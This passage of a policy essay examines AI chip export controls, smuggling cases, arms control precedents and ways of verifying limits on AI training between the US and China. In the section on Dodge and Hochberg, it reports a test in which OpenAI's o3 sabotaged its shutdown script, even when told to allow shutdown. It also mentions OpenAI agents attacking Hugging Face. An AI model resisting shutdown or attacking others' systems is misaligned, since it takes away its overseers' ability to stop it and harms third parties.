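| H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |

The Epoch AI and CNAS estimates are closer on the number of chips than on computing power because Epoch AI assumed that a larger share were newer chips. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks because Epoch AI based part of its dealer model on CNAS's.

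Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods traveling through a third port.

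Smuggling chips is profitable. In one alleged case on Epoch AI's list, about $50 million of chips sold for $103 million in China. If the chance of getting caught is one in four, a broker who cares only about expected profit would risk a fine of up to $212 million to gain $53 million. Few brokers could pay that much, so deterrence has to come mostly from the threat of prison.

### The Super Micro case

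The largest criminal case concerns servers from Super Micro, an American manufacturer. In March 2026, prosecutors charged co-founder Wally Liaw and two others with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of US AI technology to China, beginning around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).

Prosecutors allege that the group sold servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed them to brokers who sent them to China. One defendant and an accomplice allegedly used a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers, which they put on dummy servers to deceive inspectors, according to Ron Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026).

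On October 8 a contractor in the case, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Liaw, whose trial is due in March 2027, denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

The amount that reached China is also unproven. The Southeast Asian company bought the $2.5 billion of servers, but the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth went on to China, in April and May 2025. It also says that most of the company's orders ended up there, so Epoch AI assumed that the diverted servers were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

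The second-largest case in Epoch AI's smuggling model is even less certain. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but there may be another explanation, so the model allowed for the possibility that none were smuggled. In November 2026 House Democrats asked for records on the government's investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

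### Tracking chips after the sale

The Chip Security Act is meant to solve the problem of missing chips and dummy servers. It would require exporters to check where advanced chips are, using methods such as inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips themselves. To signal its location, a chip replies to a message from a server at a known place, and the delay in its reply sets an upper bound on its distance from the server.

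In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

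The weakest method the Chip Security Act permits may matter more than the strongest. The version that a House committee passed in March let Commerce choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections, and gave it up to a year to impose them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blogger's critique (Rehman, 2026), points out that an owner who knows when inspectors will come can move incriminating equipment in or out first. Statements from companies would be even easier to fake. Location signals are harder to fake, but they show only where a chip is, not who is renting it.

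The act was not yet law in early December. On December 8, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included the act's chip-tracking requirements (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House could vote that week, and Congress was on track to pass the measures with support from both parties, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

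The same bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and give Congress power over advanced chip exports. That would make it harder for a president acting alone to reverse the policy suddenly, as has happened more than once since 2022.

### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

The controls have probably reduced how much computing power China has. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China. It argued that selling China the B30A, a version of Blackwell, would greatly shrink that advantage. The actual gap in 2026 must be smaller, because the estimate assumes no smuggling and no H200 sales.

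Chinese developers also still prefer American chips when they can get them. Only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives two reasons why Chinese chips have been slow to replace American ones: they are expensive to make in large numbers without the best foreign equipment, and their software is unstable and poorly documented. US officials estimated that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025.

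Judging by its specifications, Chinese hardware is catching up. Every Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia is a potential customer for Huawei, which can use the revenue and customer feedback to improve its chips and software. The controls may therefore slow Chinese AI now while helping China build a chip industry that the United States cannot control later. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit this effect, because Huawei cannot meet the demand without that equipment.

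The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and British and American government testers compared its hacking abilities with those of leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target in 41 tests, while the best closed models did so in about 20. But it broke all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, which only closed models had done before. The strongest of those succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten.

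These results show that Chinese developers are behind on hacking tasks and catching up, but they don't establish that the controls caused the gap. Many other things affect it, including legally purchased chips and smuggled ones. Developers also have reason to hide which chips they use. DeepSeek said it had trained its models on H800s, which it could have bought legally. Allen pointed out that admitting to using H100s would have meant confessing to illegal activity.

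### Why both sides cite the same facts

People who want stricter controls and people who want to abandon them often rely on the same evidence:

| Fact | Argument for tighter controls | Argument for dropping them |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers may have supplied a third of China's compute | Better enforcement could cut off much of that supply | The controls leak, and honest exporters lose sales to criminals |
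| Chinese developers prefer Nvidia chips | The controls withhold something China cannot yet replace | Selling the chips would keep China dependent and deprive Huawei of customers |
| China's best models are close behind | Compute is one of the few advantages left to protect | Four years of controls have not produced a large lead |
| Beijing restricted H20 imports | China will seek independence whatever Washington sells | The controls taught China not to rely on American suppliers |

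The disagreement is mostly about what would have happened without the controls. Estimates usually give smuggled compute as a share of China's total, which shows little about how much the controls kept out. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of the total, China has roughly 2 million. If it would have had 5 million without any controls, they kept out 3 million and have been effective despite the smuggling. If it would have had only 2.2 million, they kept out 200,000, which may not justify the lost sales and the quarrels with allies.

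Even when export controls fail to keep chips out, they make them more expensive and harder to maintain. Smuggled chips typically cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and come without reliable support. That matters less to a government training one military model than to companies that want to serve hundreds of millions of users cheaply. If the US government mainly fears the military model, the case for the controls is weaker than it appears from the total amount of compute.

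The other unknown is how fast Huawei would have grown without the controls. China wanted its own chip industry before 2022, so the controls can't explain all of Huawei's progress. Selling China slightly older chips is a bet that this will reduce Huawei's sales more than it helps Chinese AI. Beijing can make that bet fail by refusing the chips, or by letting companies buy them while it continues to subsidise Huawei.

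### How the controls look from abroad

American officials describe the controls as defensive, but to Beijing they look like an attempt to hold back the whole country. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on the rules, says they aim to limit the compute available to Chinese companies for AI with both "military and civilian purposes". The same chips could help design missiles or read hospital scans, so the controls also keep them from hospitals.

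The 25 per cent fee makes the defensive explanation harder to believe, because if the H200 is dangerous in Chinese hands, a payment to the US Treasury does not make it safer. Washington could reply that the chip is a moderate risk and that the fee and the conditions limit sales, but an observer in Beijing could still reasonably conclude that the controls are partly a commercial weapon. When Congress moved in July 2026 to add the three chip measures to the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

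Export controls on China are an example of the security dilemma that Jervis described, in which one state's precautions make another feel less safe. China responds by building its own supply chain, which American officials may see as preparation for a conflict. These reactions don't show that the controls are a mistake. China would denounce them whether it was hostile or only felt threatened, so its anger is poor evidence of its intentions.

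Third countries have different complaints. Under the November rule, an American cloud company can bring advanced chips into Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor cannot. The exemption makes sense if American companies are easier to supervise, but it also gives them an advantage. The MATCH Act, another part of the defence bill, would push allies to stop selling China several kinds of chipmaking tools that they can sell now. Companies in those countries would lose revenue because of a policy that voters there did not choose.

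Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, argue that allies now also face a security problem: an ally could lose its best defence while its attackers keep most of their abilities. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI. Allies increasingly need frontier models to find and fix flaws in their systems, yet the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models cut off allied users without warning. Hostile hackers can still use open-weight models, or trick commercial ones into helping them.

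Few countries can afford to build their own frontier models to avoid depending on the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion each by 2027. They recommend that US allies keep copies of open-weight models and the hardware to run them, which would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. But the best open-weight models are now Chinese, and in July the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on access to them. Such restrictions could give the United States control over its allies' fallback as well.

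Allies have reacted this way before. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. If allies come to see American AI as something Washington might restrict in the same way, they will spend heavily on duplicating it, and Washington will lose some of the influence that makes its controls effective.

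Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments that control frontier AI publish their criteria and procedures for restricting it. Allies should seek advance consultation, exemptions and remedies. These governments should also encourage developers to set up schemes that preserve access for allied cyber security agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders, even when everyone else loses it.

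Published criteria would limit favouritism in export controls too, but the US government would have to revise them as companies design products to get around them. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800 chips. The government could still consult allies before each revision. Doing so would have avoided much of the anger over the diffusion rule.

Access for defenders is harder to arrange, because each organisation given access to a dual-use model is another that spies can infiltrate. Washington would have to decide which foreign agencies and companies to trust, and could use that decision to reward governments that follow its policy on China. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States. A promise of access would reassure allies more if Washington could withdraw it only on a few grounds, stated in advance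 and agreed with them.

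## Whether arms control is a sound model for AI

Export controls restrain a rival without its consent, but they leave the state that imposes them free to build whatever it likes. For both sides to hold back, they need an agreement. The best-known agreements between enemies are arms control treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several while each had thousands of nuclear warheads ready to use against the other, and each assumed that the other would cheat if it could. Arms control therefore appeals to people who want rules for AI but doubt everyone's intentions.

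### When rivals have limited their weapons

Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a limit on weapons succeeds when it is both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on whether a weapon's military value outweighs its perceived cruelty or destabilising effects. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but states have gone much further in banning chemical weapons because they find them less useful.

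Feasibility depends on four things:

- **Clarity:** states must agree on exactly what the limit covers. Complete bans have usually held up better in wartime than rules with exceptions.
- **Control:** a government must be able to make its own forces comply.
- **Verification:** each side must be able to check on the other.
- **Numbers:** the fewer countries an agreement needs, the better its chances.

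Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little. States mostly comply because they fear that if they violate it, others will respond by violating it too. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

An accident can also end restraint that rests on fear of retaliation. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both refrained from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler launched the Blitz. An AI agreement could collapse the same way, because developers do not fully control their models. If one country's AI agents attacked another's computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim might not believe it was an accident.

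AI meets most of these conditions poorly. Many armed forces expect it to transform warfare, its definition is vague, and a weapon with advanced software can look just like one without it. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that a ban on all military AI would be unworkable, but that states might limit particular uses.

### Missile silos, germs and software

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe examine why states have managed to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. They focus on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and it determines how closely states need to monitor each other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much inspectors would learn about things a treaty does not cover.

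The history of long-range missiles shows how much it matters in arms control whether military technology looks different from civilian technology. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on these missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The Americans wanted inspections to tell the two apart, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s both countries were putting missiles in underground silos, which looked nothing like space-launch sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

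Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and that are highly integrated into both sectors. A treaty on such a technology would need close inspection, but the inspectors would see too much sensitive information.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
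| Long-range missiles, since 1970 | Yes | Few uses | Treaties with various kinds of monitoring |
| Nuclear material | No, since one plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material | Few uses | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Warships | Yes | Many uses | Treaties that each state monitored with its own intelligence |
| Biological agents, since 1953 | No | Few military uses, many civilian ones | Treaty without inspections |
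| AI | Probably not | Many uses of both kinds | Vaynman and Volpe predict failure |

The theory fits most of the 29 cases Vaynman and Volpe studied, though only five were in the dead zone. They left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, including AI, so their prediction about AI goes beyond the cases they tested.

Military uses of a technology can also become easier to distinguish from civilian ones, as happened with the silos. States could in principle train and run military AI only in separate, declared data centres. They are now moving away from such separation, since the Pentagon has been buying the same models that companies sell to everyone else.

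Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit how others use AI instead of what they possess. The United States and China have begun to try this. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that officials also planned a dialogue on sharing testing methods. In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

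The incident channel is useful even between enemies, because neither side wants a war over an accident like the one in 1940. The promise about human involvement is weaker. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that a week later neither government had explained how it would work. An outsider cannot see whether an officer considered a machine's advice or simply pressed a button. Each side will probably keep humans involved only as much as it would have without the promise.

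### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

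The cover story was plausible because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory use much of the same equipment. Inspections might have helped, but companies also had secrets to protect. In the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against adding verification to the convention, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The US government rejected a draft verification system in 2001, and the convention still has no effective way to check compliance.

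The lack of inspections also hurt the side that complied, because it could not prove its innocence. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, later said he had believed the Americans had a secret programme of their own until he visited their old facilities in 1991.

The United States lost little by complying with the Biological Weapons Convention, even though the Soviet Union cheated. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones. The Soviet programme was extremely dangerous, but it did not leave the United States defenceless. The convention shows that a determined state can break an unverified promise for years, but also that such a promise can be tolerable when the other side can survive the cheating.

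An AI treaty would in one respect be even easier to evade than a ban on biological weapons, because a model trained for civilian use may need no new factory to become a weapon. But training a frontier model is harder to hide than growing anthrax. It takes thousands of scarce chips and as much electricity as a small city uses.

### The missile treaty that worked for three decades

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700. Inspectors watched the destruction and used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

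The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and each side then relied on its own intelligence. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations in return. The United States withdrew in 2019, also complaining that China, which had never joined the treaty, was building many such missiles.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty removed a class of weapons for about three decades, even though its signatories were enemies when they signed it. When one side apparently cheated, the other noticed, and it withdrew five years after making the accusation public. That delay was tolerable for a cruise missile, but someone cheating on an AI agreement could train several generations of models in five years.

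### Dodge and Hochberg's case against AI arms control

In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, published a forceful attack on the whole idea. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue from four premises:

1. The rule of law would make the United States obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China did not.
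2. China is behind in AI and would use a treaty to catch up.
3. Arms control works by counting and capping weapons, and nobody can count or cap AI.
4. History shows that cheaters gain from arms control.

They conclude that the United States should refuse any such treaty, deny China the inputs to AI and advance as fast as possible.

The premise about law has some support. Morrow found that democratic institutions can make a country more likely to keep complying after its enemy has cheated. But the Soviet Union had no independent courts either, and it destroyed more than twice as many missiles under the INF Treaty as the United States did. It had accepted inspectors who could see whether it complied, so the premise is a strong reason to reject an unverified treaty but a weaker reason to reject a verified one. The United States can also leave treaties that no longer suit it, as it did with the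 INF Treaty in 2019.

The premise about catching up depends largely on the premise about law. If both countries really stopped, the leader would stay ahead, so China could catch up only by cheating or by obtaining technology through the treaty itself. Dodge and Hochberg give a good example of the second danger. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", which shared civilian nuclear technology, and some of that technology and some of the people trained to use it ended up in weapons programmes.

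Their evidence that China wants AI arms control is thinner, consisting mainly of a Chinese action plan and a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, both from July 2025. By their account, these offer cooperation, shared technology and governance frameworks, which do not amount to a cap on China's own models. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it has caught up with the United States.

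Dodge and Hochberg point out that a single model can do legal work, write phishing emails and help design proteins, which is a serious objection to any treaty that tries to separate good models from bad ones. (They say Claude largely wrote the part of the article that makes this argument.) But they also say that computing time cannot be inspected or capped, and then propose controlling chips, which can be counted. Counting chips is much harder inside a rival's territory than at the factory that sells them, so a cap would need inspectors or something equally reliable.

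Critics of arms control use history selectively when they cite Germany's violation of the Treaty of Versailles. The other powers knew Germany was violating the treaty and chose not to act, so better inspection would not have helped. It is also unclear whether Germany would have rearmed more slowly without the treaty. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a better example for the critics, and the INF Treaty is a good example against them. Cheating has worked best where a treaty had no inspections or where nobody was willing to respond.

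Dodge and Hochberg's own remedy also needs enforcement. They want strict export controls on hardware, cloud access, software and talent, but concede that current enforcement is "leaky". They cite a Reuters review of more than 50 public tender documents, which found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. They also cite estimates that the West could lose half of its advantage in these inputs in five to ten years, and think it can get the longer period only with proper controls.

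Their preference for export controls over a treaty, when both can be evaded, is still reasonable if China is hostile. Export controls let the United States keep its own AI programme at full speed even if some chips reach China, whereas a treaty that China violates would restrain the American programme for no benefit.

However, export controls do not address accidents with American models. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe a test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the testers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. If this behaviour is as worrying as Dodge and Hochberg suggest, developing AI as fast as possible carries a risk that they do not weigh.

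### Acting early, or copying the nuclear institutions

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, agree that AI fits badly with treaties that define, count and monitor weapons, but conclude that governments should seek restraint before armed forces depend on the technology. In April 2026 their research centre brought more than 100 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and weapons laboratories to Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers then published seven principles, including one that would keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under meaningful human control and another that would oblige AI developers to help governments anticipate risks.

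History gives some support to acting early. States successfully banned nuclear weapons on the seabed and blinding lasers before any military relied on them. But early rules can also miss important cases. Before the First World War, states banned poison gas only when it was released from projectiles, so Germany's first large chlorine attack, which used canisters, was technically legal.

A hostile government or company could endorse the Asilomar principles without having to follow them, because the principles have no inspectors or penalties. They are more useful for helping officials and developers who already want restraint to agree on its details. Shaw and colleagues note that existing forums are doing badly at this. The 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, after negotiators deleted every mention of AI from the draft.

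Belfield's plan, written in 2024 and posted online in 2025, has more force behind it. It would build four institutions, two of them modelled directly on nuclear ones:

- **Domestic rules:** governments would require risk assessments, and perhaps official approval, before companies train models above a set amount of compute.
- **An International AI Agency:** like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would set safety standards, monitor compliance and spread the technology's benefits.
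- **A Secure Chips Agreement:** like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would let members export the best AI chips only to countries that meet the agency's standards.
- **A joint project:** the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models together.

The chips give countries a selfish reason to comply. Belfield points out that many steps in making them involve only one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between six and 59 manufacturers. Chips also become obsolete quickly, so a country cannot stockpile them and then ignore the rules. Belfield also argues that training AI requires enormous, visible data centres, in response to critics who say it is intangible software.

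That reply depends on training continuing to need so much compute. Belfield admits that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, changed this. Some capable models, such as DeepSeek's, already fall below the usual compute threshold. The plan would also take time, since the IAEA took more than a decade after its founding to settle its model agreement on inspections. And requiring official approval for training runs would give a hostile government at home the leverage that Patel fears.

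The biggest gap in the plan is China's likely absence. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of US allies because of espionage fears, the existing chip controls and general hostility between the US and China. The Soviet Union, by contrast, was a founding member of the IAEA. Without China, the plan could stop careless development in friendly countries and keep chips from others, but it would restrain the main rival no more than Dodge and Hochberg's export controls do. It would at least let China regain access to chips by meeting the agency's standards.

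### Parity and the fear of a decisive lead

Nuclear arms control also had the advantage, which no institution can copy, that each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Fujimoto and Benz recount that in the 1940s and 1950s, when the United States was far ahead, its policy was to lock in the lead. By the early 1960s much of that lead had disappeared and both sides had this ability to retaliate. The main treaties to limit their arsenals came after that.

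Mutual vulnerability made small-scale cheating almost pointless. If a country can already retaliate with 1,000 warheads, a rival that secretly builds another 50 gains very little. Inspectors could therefore miss small violations as long as they caught the large ones.

A lead in AI might be different from a lead in weapons. If AI can speed up its own development or find a way to disable a rival's weapons, a hidden project could matter more than everything a treaty covers. The leading country would then have little reason to stop, and its rival would have little reason to agree to stay behind permanently.

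Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI treaty is worth 10 to a country because it reduces accidents and spending. If the country would lose 20 from successful cheating by its rival, the treaty is worth signing as long as it raises the chance of that loss by less than 50 percentage points. If the loss would be 1,000, the limit is one percentage point, and few inspection systems could guarantee that. Only the increase in risk counts, because the rival may also win the race without a treaty. A country that expects to lose the race may therefore find that even an imperfect treaty makes it safer, while the leader finds the same treaty too risky.

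According to Fujimoto and Benz, Kissinger and Allison point out further differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments built the bomb. AI also changes so quickly that the technology may be out of date by the time diplomats finish negotiating about it.

Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would be decisive. Followers have so far caught up within months on many tasks, and a country with nuclear submarines could still retaliate against an attacker that had better software. Rivals would then remain vulnerable to each other, as they are with nuclear weapons, and a treaty could survive some cheating. This depends on whether AI can undermine nuclear forces. Kissinger and Allison's *The Path to AI Arms Control* and Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) both discuss that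 question.

Some strategists want to create a new mutual vulnerability. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for a visible attack, whereas this scheme would require a state to strike first, based on intelligence about a secret project, and a mistake could start the war the scheme was meant to prevent.

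A shared danger might give rivals a stronger reason to cooperate. If leaders in Washington and Beijing both believed they could lose control of their own AI systems, each would have a reason to slow down even while ahead. The superpowers had seen Hiroshima before they negotiated about nuclear weapons. No AI accident has been nearly as destructive, so a government that trusts its own developers may fear only its rival's systems.

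## Verifying limits on AI between states that distrust each other

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, which is far from certain, each would want evidence that the other was complying. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a simple version of such an agreement. Before either country starts a training run above a set amount of compute on covered chips, it must declare the run and accept monitoring of it.

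This agreement gives each country warning of what the other is building, without capping what either may build. Both might value that warning if neither is confident of keeping a lead. National laws would make AI developers, cloud providers and owners of large computing clusters keep records of how they use their chips. A secretariat run by both countries would compare the records with other evidence and ask to visit a site if the two did not match. The examples below set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as California's SB 53 does.

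*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says the secretariat would have to confirm that declared runs are what the developer says they are, and that there are no undeclared runs in known or hidden data centres. A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so excellent inspections of declared sites achieve little if nobody can find the undeclared ones.

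### Counting chips and finding data centres

The secretariat would begin with an inventory of chips. New chips are fairly easy to count because few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. This would require China to let inspectors into the factories that make Huawei's chips.

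Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Smuggled chips add to the number unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the best-funded developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so the inventory also has to cover much more than their chips.

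A country can use satellites to find another country's large data centres without its permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs big cooling towers, which are unusual for a building of that size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. But a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

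Electricity records help in a similar way, if the other country shares them. Data centres draw steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors can therefore use high readings to choose which sites to visit, but cannot identify a data centre from those readings alone.

These methods work much less well against a government that is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, in that case, nobody could rule out a secret data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They caution that their figures come from public research and that intelligence agencies may do better.

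A site of that size could break the agreement. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice, 100,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month, and 10,000 would take almost ten months.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the owner uses them for. The same cluster can train a new model one week and run a finished one for customers the next. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a result in which software told AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested such software against owners who disguise their work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a government could also split a large training run across several innocent-looking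 sites.

Network traffic can also provide evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would compute and timestamp a hash of everything entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal their content. The owner would later have to show that its declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. This would expose an undeclared run in a known data centre but would not help find a hidden data centre.

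Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals and record which data it used in between. An inspector would pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them on a computer both countries trust, and check whether the result matches the later copy. Researchers have not yet made this method both secure and efficient enough for a treaty.

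The most ambitious idea is for the chips to produce the evidence. An H100 already has a secure area that can use a key built in by the manufacturer to sign a statement about the software the chip is running. A chip that could also sign a reliable count of its operations would give the secretariat almost exactly what it needs. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that these secure areas did not yet support work spread over many chips, and frontier training uses thousands. It cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop the necessary features, and four more years to get them into wide use. China would also have to trust that chips designed in America contained no hidden way to spy on it.

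Some verification methods need no new technology. Governments could protect and reward whistleblowers, let inspectors interview engineers, and use their own spies. Baker and colleagues think such measures could give some assurance with little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

| What inspectors check | What works today | What is still a proposal |
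|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Trade data, sales records and counts during visits | A registry that follows every advanced chip |
| Power use | Satellite images and electricity records for large sites | Reliably telling AI training from other heavy computing |
| Network links | Cloud companies' own traffic records | Recording devices that both countries trust |
| Workload records | Software that recognises training if the owner cooperates | Repeating part of a run to prove what the owner did |
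| The chips' own reports | Signed statements from single chips | Signed, tamper-resistant counts from whole clusters |

Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. For now, the reference agreement would have to rely mainly on site visits, satellites, spies and whistleblowers.

### How much access is enough, and how much is too much

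*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why two states often fail to make an agreement that would benefit both. Inspectors need enough access to deter cheating, but the same access may reveal secrets that their government could use against the country they inspect. An agreement is possible only if some level of access deters cheating without revealing too much.

Their model shows how to find the lower limit. Without its discount for future gains, a state complies when

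[λ + τ(1 − λ)]R ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects one that has not yet succeeded. R is the benefit of the agreement, which the state loses if the other side learns that it cheated. G is the state's gain if the programme succeeds, and k is the programme's cost. λ also appears on the left because the model assumes that a successful programme becomes public at once.

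Suppose, with invented figures, that λ is 20 per cent, R is 20, G is 50 and k is 1. The state complies if monitoring has at least a 31 per cent chance of detecting the programme. If the state thinks a lead in AI would be almost decisive, so that G is 90, the required chance of detection rises to 81 per cent.

The upper limit is the most access a country can grant before its rival would do better by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement. Suppose this is the access that gives a 60 per cent chance of detection:

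```
Chance of detection, in per cent

G = 50   0 -------- 31 ======== 60 --------------- 100
                  deters       safe
                  Any level from 31 to 60 works.

G = 90   0 -------------------- 60 ...... 81 ----- 100
                               safe     deters
                  No level works.
```

AI may be harder to monitor than this suggests, because a state could train a powerful model and keep it secret. If monitoring is the only way to expose the cheating, the minimum rises to 45 per cent in the first case and 85 per cent in the second.

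In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This assumes that complete access would expose every violation, which is doubtful for AI because inspectors cannot search every building that might hold 1,000 chips. But it shows why methods that protect secrets could matter as much as methods that detect more violations.

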